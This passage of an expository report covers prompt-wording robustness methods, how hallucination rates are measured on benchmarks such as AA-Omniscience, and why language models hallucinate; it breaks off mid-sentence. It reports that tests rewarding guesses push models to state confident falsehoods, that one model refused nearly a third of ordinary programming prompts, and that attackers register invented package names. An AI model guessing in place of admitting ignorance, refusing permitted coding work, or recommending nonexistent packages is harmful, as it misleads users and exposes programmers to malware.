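L is the usual loss for a wrong answer, p and p′ are the model's output probabilities for the two prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from their average m = (p + p′)/2:

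JS(p, p′) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ p′ log(p′/m).

Suppose the assistant gives "5 mg" a probability of 0.9 when the drug is spelt correctly and 0.4 when it is misspelt, and gives the remaining probability to "10 mg" in each case. The divergence is about 0.15. It falls to zero whether both probabilities of "5 mg" become 0.9 or both become 0.1, so only the first two terms of the loss favour the right answer.

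In Sadrieh's tests, this method beat every alternative on the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. Sadrieh attributes this to consistency that does not carry over to new tasks. The choice of λ may also have contributed, because Sadrieh tuned it only on the smaller Llama model.

### Training on the majority answer

The loss above needs correct answers, which are expensive to collect. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, replace them with the model's own majority answer. The method works in four steps:

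1. The model answers the same question in 4 to 15 wordings.
2. If more than half of the answers agree, the software treats that answer as correct. Otherwise it skips the question.
3. Training makes the majority answer more probable under every wording.
4. A second loss pulls the output probabilities for dissenting or unsure wordings towards the average for the most confident majority wordings.

The researchers tested the method on 11 classification datasets. With a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, the chance that two wordings gave the same answer rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. A Llama model of the same size improved by similar amounts. Step 3 alone raised F1 by 8.4 points, nearly as much as the full method's 8.9. F1 also rose on other datasets, in 74 of 80 combinations of training and test data.

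The majority answer may be wrong. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised the Qwen model's agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered its already very low F1 score from 11.5 to 10.0. If most wordings of a question lead the hospital assistant to the old 10 mg dose, this method would train it to give that dose every time.

A test that measures only agreement would record this as progress. Sadrieh therefore also calculates the variation between wordings for just the questions that the model answers correctly under at least one wording. Before and after training, a hospital should also count the questions that the assistant gets wrong under every wording.

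### Correcting a systematic shift

Typing errors may push a model's internal values in a particular direction instead of scattering them evenly. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) estimate this shift and subtract it, a method they call debiasing for robustness. They run the model on clean prompts and on many randomly altered copies, then fit a simple formula that predicts the shift from the model's internal values. The method doesn't need correct answers to the prompts or full retraining, and it adds almost no computation when the model is in use.

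Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero. One question scores 2 and another −4, and typing errors lower both scores by 3. The first answer wrongly becomes "no", but adding 3 to every score corrects it. If the errors instead push "yes" scores down and "no" scores up, adding a single constant can't restore both. A correction that varies with the input can do better, but it may still fail. On some tasks, random changes to the input improved accuracy, so no correction was needed.

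The table gives average results for the input-dependent correction on classification tasks. Format changes affect the prompt's layout, while text changes include typing errors and invisible characters.

| Change | Model | Accuracy lost to the change | Share of that loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo 3 7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
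| Format | Qwen 3 8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo 3 7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen 3 8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The correction can lower accuracy on clean prompts by more than it raises accuracy on changed ones. For Llama with text changes, it recovers 66.4% of a 21.3% loss, a gain of about 14%, but clean prompts lose 16.4%. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about half of all prompts contained such changes. Zhou and colleagues add a setting that favours clean prompts. They also chose tasks on which the changes had lowered accuracy, so the benefit on a randomly chosen task would probably be smaller.

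In early results on short generated answers, the effect of the correction depends on which layer is corrected. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, text changes lowered Qwen's accuracy by 35.9 points. Correcting the first layer recovered 87.5% of that loss, but correcting a late layer lowered accuracy further.

### Long answers

Changing a prompt may affect only a few statements in a long answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a response can stay similar overall while a number, a medical condition or the conclusion changes. Such a change would barely increase a penalty averaged over the whole text.

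Their training method splits the answer into segments at punctuation marks and matches the segments produced under the clean and the perturbed prompt. For each of the U segments it calculates a drift d, based on the cosine distance between the segments' internal vectors. The loss is

(1/U) Σ d + (1/β) log Σ exp(βd).

The first term is the average drift. The second is close to the largest single drift when β is large, so one badly changed sentence counts heavily even in a long summary.

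Results for summarising news and medical articles were mixed. With Mistral 7B on medical articles, perturbations lowered overlap with the reference summary by an average of 7.5% under this method and 12.4% under SMART, an older one. But the method's summaries of clean and perturbed inputs were less similar in meaning to each other than SMART's. Because it relies on cosine distance, the method may also miss a change in a drug's dose.

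### Majority voting

A developer who cannot change the model can ask it several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each of five answers is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 6% but takes about five times the computation. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), an early version of the method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, though the gain shrinks as single answers become more accurate.

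The calculation changes if the answers share errors. Suppose the model always gets 15% of questions wrong because of a misconception and answers the rest correctly 94% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 80%, but a vote of five now raises it only to 85%. Voting removes almost all the random errors but none of the shared ones, so adding more votes cannot raise the accuracy above 85%.

Different models can make the same mistakes, and a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same legal questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

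A common formula expresses this loss as a number of effective votes. For N votes whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between votes is 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models grading other models' answers was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.51 for a panel of ten, and found that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

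*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) argues that repeated answers from one model can already be nearly independent. Nitarach had a model attempt 50 olympiad-level problems eight times each. Prompting the attempts with different strategies produced scores of 38 to 40, compared with an average of 39.3 for identical prompts, so varying the prompts brought no reliable gain. His evidence for independence is weaker. He reports a negative correlation on all 19 problems where he could calculate one, but his formula compares each problem's votes with that same problem's average. With N attempts, the result is −1/(N − 1), or −0.14 for eight attempts, whatever the model answers.

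Voting can make a system more sensitive to wording. Suppose an assistant chooses between 5 mg and 10 mg, and is right 80% of the time when the prompt is spelled correctly but 40% of the time when it contains a misspelling. Taking the majority of five answers to the same prompt raises the first figure to 94% and lowers the second to 32%, so the gap grows from 40 to 62 percentage points. Repeating a prompt reduces random variation but reinforces whichever answer that prompt usually produces. A developer who wants stability under rewording has to collect votes from different wordings, and correct the spelling in at least some of them.

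For free-text answers, software must also decide which ones mean the same thing before it can count them. If the votes are split, the system can abstain. Developers also use such disagreement to detect hallucinations.

### What certificates for language models prove

Certificates for language models cover much less than those for image classifiers. The text versions of randomized smoothing need many runs per prompt and apply mainly to classification. Zhou and colleagues propose a certificate that needs less computation. It uses the margin by which the right answer outscores the alternatives, and how far random changes to the prompt typically move that margin. If the margin is large enough, the model still answers correctly on at least 90% of the randomly altered prompts.

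Debiasing increased the share of questions that could be certified. For Qwen with format changes, the share rose from 9.4% to 55.7%, but for Olmo with text changes it rose only from 8.8% to 13.5%. The models' accuracy on altered versions of the certified questions was close to 100%, so the 90% guarantee is cautious. A separate guarantee covers new questions from the same source, but the highest average accuracy it guaranteed on altered prompts was only 42.8%.

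These certificates cover random changes of the kinds the researchers sampled, not wording chosen to mislead the model. They also allow up to one altered version in ten to fail, which is too many for a hospital that tolerates 1%. In tasks with more than two possible answers, certifying a question typically requires knowing the right answer, which the hospital lacks when a doctor asks something new. The first token decides the answer in the certified tasks, whereas a patient summary contains hundreds of tokens. Li and colleagues state that their method for long answers provides no certificates.

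## How a hallucination rate is measured

An assistant can be perfectly stable and still hallucinate, for example by inventing the same penicillin allergy however the nurse words the request. A deployment requirement therefore needs a separate measure of hallucination. Testers calculate the rate by counting the hallucinations and dividing by a total, but they first have to decide which statements count as hallucinations, which total to use and how to check thousands of answers. The same set of answers can give a rate of 40% or 87%, depending on the total.

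### False statements and unsupported statements

An answer is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with a source the model received, such as a patient's record. It can be one without the other. If a clerk entered the wrong dose in the record, an assistant that repeats it in a summary is faithful but wrong. If the assistant adds that amlodipine can cause swollen ankles, which is true but not mentioned in the record, that statement is unfaithful.

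The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of whether Google's AI-generated search summaries were correct and whether the linked pages supported them. For the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches, using questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions developed by OpenAI. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. But they also became harder to verify, as the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%.

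Researchers who study summaries and translations often use "hallucination" only for statements that are unfaithful to the source text. Checkers then need only that text and don't have to settle what is true, which may be disputed or may change. Bang and colleagues instead use the model's training data as the reference. Tests of general knowledge count wrong answers from memory as hallucinations, since the model is given no source text. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses authoritative publications as the reference, whatever the model's training data contained.

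Research on summaries also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not mention. Giving amlodipine's old 10 mg dose as the current one is intrinsic, and the invented penicillin allergy is extrinsic. Extrinsic errors are harder to check. A checker can refute the 10 mg dose with a single line of the record, but has to search the whole record before concluding that nothing supports the allergy.

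### Which total to divide by

Suppose three models each answer the same 1,000 questions and may skip any they are unsure of.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 540 | 300 | 900 |
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| Skipped | 60 | 600 | 20 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 43% | 25% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of non-correct responses | 87% | 14% | 80% |
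| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 14 | 20 | 82 |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than model A whichever total the tester divides by, although B gets far fewer questions right. The choice of total matters more when comparing B with C. Model C gives the fewest wrong answers and the most right ones. But when the total is non-correct responses (wrong, partly right or skipped), C's rate is almost six times B's, because C has only 100 such responses and 80 of them are wrong.

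A hospital can use the share of all questions to estimate how many false answers its staff will see in a day. A doctor can use the share of attempts to judge how far to trust an answer on the screen. Developers who want to train a model to abstain can use the share of non-correct responses, which measures how often the model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the correct one. A requirement that capped only this last rate at 20% would accept B and reject C. The rates per question and per attempt are more useful for a hospital, together with coverage, which is 94% for A, 40% for B and 98% for C.

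Subtracting wrong answers from right ones assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong dose did five times as much harm as a right one does good, model B would score 30 − 5 × 10 = −20, lower than the score of a model that skipped every question. Model C would still score 50.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too dependent on one text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the system narrowed it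 to a 2020 Privy Council case. The system also tested the questions on leading models to filter them for difficulty.

The models have no search tools and receive no documents. Their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the response counts as not attempted.

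If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), and

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate here is the share of non-correct responses, the measure on which model C did badly. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

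At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got slightly more questions right (39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus), but on the questions they didn't get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81% of the time and Grok 4 64%, instead of declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth, and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for each wrong answer. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health, so a hospital could not rely on the overall score.

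Ten months later, the leading models scored above 40 but reached those scores in very different ways. The table shows results on version 1. They come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), except those for Claude Fable 5.1, which come from an Artificial Analysis release note (2026). The share of wrong answers and Fable's net score are calculated from the other figures.

| Model, version 1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
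|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | about 8% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | about 19% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | about 24% | about 43 |

The three net scores are almost equal, but Fable gave more right answers than Argon and roughly three times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on whether the user checks the answers. A researcher who verifies everything might prefer Fable, while a nurse without time to check would be safer with Argon.

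Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is 15% on version 1 and 4% on version 1.1, so a rate quoted without its version could be off by a factor of almost four.

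At the start of November 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score implies that it answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly, or 69% of those it did not get right. The same arithmetic gives Carbon about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Per hundred questions on this test, Fable 5.1 therefore gives nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones.

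A low hallucination rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model. A late leaderboard for version 1 of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. This model is small enough to run on a phone and can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the rest. A model can also decline questions it could have answered correctly, and the rate does not penalise this.

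### Checking long answers claim by claim

A patient summary may contain thirty statements, and a single grade for the whole text hides how many are false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard solution in *FActScore*, which they tested on short biographies. The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
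2. Software retrieves passages from a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia, that bear on each fact.
3. A model judges whether the passages support the fact.
4. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts, averaged over the texts.

Human annotators found support for 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The automated version of this check came within two percentage points of the human scores. That result is now dated, but later methods keep the same structure.

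Suppose the hospital assistant writes, "The patient has taken amlodipine 5 mg once a day since March 2024 for high blood pressure." This sentence makes five claims, about the drug, dose, frequency, start date and reason. If only the date is wrong, the hallucination rate is 20% per claim but 100% per sentence. A splitter that treats the dose and frequency as one claim would raise the per-claim rate to 25% for the same text. Two laboratories can therefore compare per-claim rates only if they use the same splitting rules.

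Dividing by the number of claims also rewards padding. An assistant can halve its rate by adding as many obviously true statements as it already makes, while the false allergy stays where it was. It can also lower the rate by writing only what it is sure of and leaving out the rest. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, tried to correct for short answers. They check each fact with Google searches and combine precision, P, with a measure of completeness, R. If S facts have support, N do not, and a reader wants K facts, then

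P = S / (S + N), R = min(S/K, 1), and score = 2PR / (P + R).

With K = 20, an answer with nine supported facts and one false one scores 0.60, while an answer with 24 supported facts and six false ones scores 0.89. This trade-off may suit an encyclopedia article, but a hospital would hardly accept five more false statements in exchange for a fuller summary. Reporting false claims and missing information separately would suit a hospital better.

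Their automated checker agreed with human annotators on 72% of individual facts. The researchers examined 100 disagreements more closely and found that the checker was right in 76. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard too, especially when annotators are rushed.

Some current tests fail an entire document for a single serious error. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 tasks in which an AI agent produces legal documents. Three AI judges grade each document, and a task scores zero if the document contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. MLCR-AA asks 60 questions about long medical records. According to Artificial Analysis, an answer passes if at least two of the three judges find that it is complete and does not contradict the record. Under this rule, the invented penicillin allergy might pass,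 since a record that mentions no allergies does not contradict it.

### Faithfulness tests for summaries

A summary is easier to check than a biography because the source document contains everything the model is supposed to use. The software company Vectara publishes a leaderboard based on summaries. Each model must summarise a set of documents using only the facts they contain. A separate model, trained to recognise unsupported text, compares each summary with its document and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below a cutoff.

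The best models had hallucination rates of 0.6% and 0.7% on the leaderboard's original documents in October 2025, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate, but Trails ChatGPT o4-mini*. Vectara has since replaced the dataset, and the software site CodingFleet notes that many recent models were still missing from the new ranking in May 2026. The old figures are therefore weak evidence about current models.

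Vectara's hallucination rates can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, because Vectara counts summaries of a supplied text, while AA-Omniscience counts responses to questions that the model must answer from memory. A model can score well on Vectara's test by copying sentences from the document, even if it leaves out the most important one.

Rates per summary and per claim also differ greatly. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that a summary of 20 claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

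1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If each claim in a summary has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with 40 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a 1% hallucination rate for an assistant that makes errors in a third of its summaries. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by reporting the average number of errors per summary.

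### Invented software packages

Checking whether a software package exists is much more clear-cut than checking whether a summary is faithful. Packages are ready-made pieces of software that programmers install by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and upload malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who installs the package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

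In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models the 39,969 programming prompts from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues. Software extracted the package names from the models' install commands and import statements. In November 2026, Churilov looked up each candidate name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if every check found nothing. Absent names counted as hallucinations, as did names registered only after the model produced them.

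| Model | Invented, as a share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package, as a share of all responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per response, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. A refusal contains no package names, so it lowers the rate per response but doesn't affect the rate per mention. Without the refusals, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per response would be about 3.1%, the third highest of the five. Even its measured rate per response is not statistically significantly lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning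 to save money, which may have affected both its refusals and its errors.

The rates are close to those of the best commercial models from 2024. Spracklen and colleagues found an average of 5.2% for commercial models, with GPT-4 Turbo lowest at 3.59%, and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, falls within the commercial range. The five models date from October 2025 to March 2026, and later ones may do better. Churilov did not test coding agents that can look up a name before recommending it, and these may also do better.

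The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products. An earlier version of the list had been public by mistake for six months, which allowed Churilov to test how quickly attackers take up such names. During that time, somebody registered about 1% of the invented names on the list and about 1% of those not on it. The comparison was small and could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more. At least one newly registered package contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

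### Errors made by AI graders

Checking thousands of answers by hand is too slow for most testers, so a language model usually does the grading, and its mistakes distort the rate. Let r be the true share of claims that are hallucinations, s the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f.

Suppose the grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 2% of sound claims. If 20% of an assistant's claims are hallucinations, the measured rate is 19.6%, close to the true rate. If only 1% are hallucinations, the measured rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged claims are sound. A grader can therefore be accurate enough to rank poor models but not to show that a good model meets a strict limit.

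A tester who knows s and f can correct the result:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

For the second assistant, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. The hospital would have to estimate s and f by having pharmacists check a sample of the grader's decisions, including claims that it passed. Even a small error in f matters, because if f were actually 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be about 0.4% instead of 1%.

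The grader's instructions also affect the measured rate, as Fox and colleagues showed with strict and lenient reviews of medical notes. Even careful instructions can contain contradictions. The original prompt published by Jackson and colleagues counts 100.2 million as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but counts 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million. It also accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres, although another rule requires numbers to match to the last significant figure.

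Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as their first grader because its grades matched human grades better than those of three alternatives. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience uses GPT-5.6 Luna. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced graders across its wider index of model capability, which includes AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' index scores changed by less than a point and one changed by 2.7 points, though the same update also changed one of the tests. A shift of that size could reorder models with similar scores or determine whether a system passes a fixed threshold.

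Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and language models on a panel make many of the same ones. Oumi used a single model to check Google's summaries, and that model's errors could have raised or lowered the 91% figure.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

If the reference answer is wrong, a correct response counts as a hallucination. Google objected to Oumi's test partly for this reason, saying that SimpleQA contains incorrect information. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will then appear to hallucinate on 2% of them. As a share of non-correct responses, its hallucination rate will be 100%, because it seems to miss only the questions with wrong reference answers. As models improve, these benchmark errors make up more of the non-correct total, so rates based on that total become less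 reliable.

In Churilov's study, the checking method had a large effect on the measured rate, even though checking whether a package exists seems like a simple lookup. Earlier versions of the study used lists of package names from 2025 and reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. Switching to live registry checks and better rules lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of package mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of those removed, 189 came from correct code in which the name used to import a package differs from the name used to install it. Another 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model recommended them.

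Leaked questions usually lower the measured rate, because a model that has seen a question and its answer in training can repeat the answer without knowing much else about the subject. The prompts that Churilov reused had been public since January 2025, and he did not test the models on new ones, so the true rates may be higher than 3.63% to 5.02%. Keeping most questions private reduces this risk. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions of version 1.1 at launch, before developers could have trained on the newly published ones. The results were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Because the two sets are equally difficult, a future model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them in training.

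### Why a benchmark rate is a poor estimate of the rate in use

Benchmark designers select hard questions because easy ones don't distinguish good models from better ones. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during the benchmark's development. AA-Omniscience's questions are also chosen for difficulty. Version 1.1 removed the easiest ones, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not changed. Other benchmarks, such as HalluHard, are also designed to be difficult.

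Suppose 95% of the questions that clinicians ask an assistant are routine and it answers 0.5% of them wrongly, while it gets 30% of the rest wrong. Its error rate in use is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 2%.

A benchmark made up only of the hard questions would give an inflated rate of 30%. A test of short, clearly worded questions may instead understate the rate by missing the fabrications that appear in a summary of a long and disorganised record.

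Even within a single study, the hallucination rate can depend on where the questions come from. Churilov took some prompts from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions, and generated others with a language model. Depending on the subset, the five models together invented 2.3% to 3.1% of the packages they mentioned in response to the programmers' questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% in response to the generated ones. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate ranged from 1.5% to 6.3%. He suggests that generated prompts differ more from the text the models learned from, and regards rates from the programmers' questions as a lower limit for real use. But developers' own requests may resemble either kind, and finding out which would require collecting them.

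A benchmark may also test a different system from the one in use. AA-Omniscience withholds search tools and documents to measure what a model can answer from its training alone. The hospital assistant is given the patient's record, and its most likely errors are misreading that record or stating things it doesn't contain. A low rate on AA-Omniscience would be weak evidence that the assistant avoids these errors. The hospital has to test the assistant on its own clinicians' questions, and how many questions it needs depends on how low a rate it wants to prove.

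## Why language models hallucinate

Developers train a language model in two stages, and both contribute to hallucination. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which makes some false statements statistically unavoidable. In post-training, developers adjust the model to give useful answers, but they usually judge it by tests that reward guessing. The lowest hallucination rate developers can promise depends on how much each stage contributes and whether some hallucination is impossible to remove.

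### From predicting text to stating falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a base model, meaning one that has completed only pretraining, must make false statements if it predicts text well, even when its training text contains none. Their example is a sentence about what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. People write many such sentences, so a good predictor must assign them a high probability. But if the model generates one with a plausible name, dish and restaurant, the sentence is almost certainly false.

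Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reached a more general result by comparing the generation of valid statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In their imaginary test, half of the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the model learned from, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "judged valid" if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

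err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is its error rate in the is-it-valid test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that lie above the probability threshold. A well-calibrated base model therefore generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements, provided that possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements.

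Suppose the only possible statements are the 365 dates on which a patient might have been born, and the right one is missing from the model's training data. The model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%. The model names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

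The factor of two arises because a model can misclassify a statement in either direction. If it classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, and so more than twice the error's weight in the test, 1/(2|E|). If it classifies a valid statement as invalid, it gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still gives the statements below the threshold as much total probability as they have in real text. The missing probability therefore goes to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are errors.

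Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made such a simple improvement already.

### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its training text. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and Vempala used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person, then about 20% of future mentions should concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A base model can only guess those birthdays, so it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

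The original bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

Here s is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods, and n is the size of the training set. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know":

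err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%, minus any miscalibration. With a million examples it is about 8%, so the rule of thumb that 20% of facts seen once means 20% errors holds only for very large training sets.

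In the theorem, the once-mentioned birthdays matter only because they indicate how many others are missing from the training data. The model could memorise every once-mentioned birthday and still be wrong about the people it has never read about.

Both bounds assume error-free training text and facts that no rule can predict. The original bound also assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true. The later one assumes that questions resemble the training examples, and that each has a single correct answer that can be written only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions, such as errors in the training text, to raise the rate further. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a base model would copy how often that answer appears,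 without necessarily giving it to the questions it can't answer.

Experiments support the predicted relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to some training examples. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. This fits the theory, since a larger δ lowers the minimum rate. However, the simulations were small, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in commercial models.

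The singleton argument explains some hallucinations much better than others. Country capitals appear many times in any large training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, in catalogues, reference lists and CVs, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles accurately. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it replied 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it reads tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, answered correctly.

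### Why models keep guessing after post-training

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and the final model, so the scores can favour guessing even if nobody trains a model on the tests.

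Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

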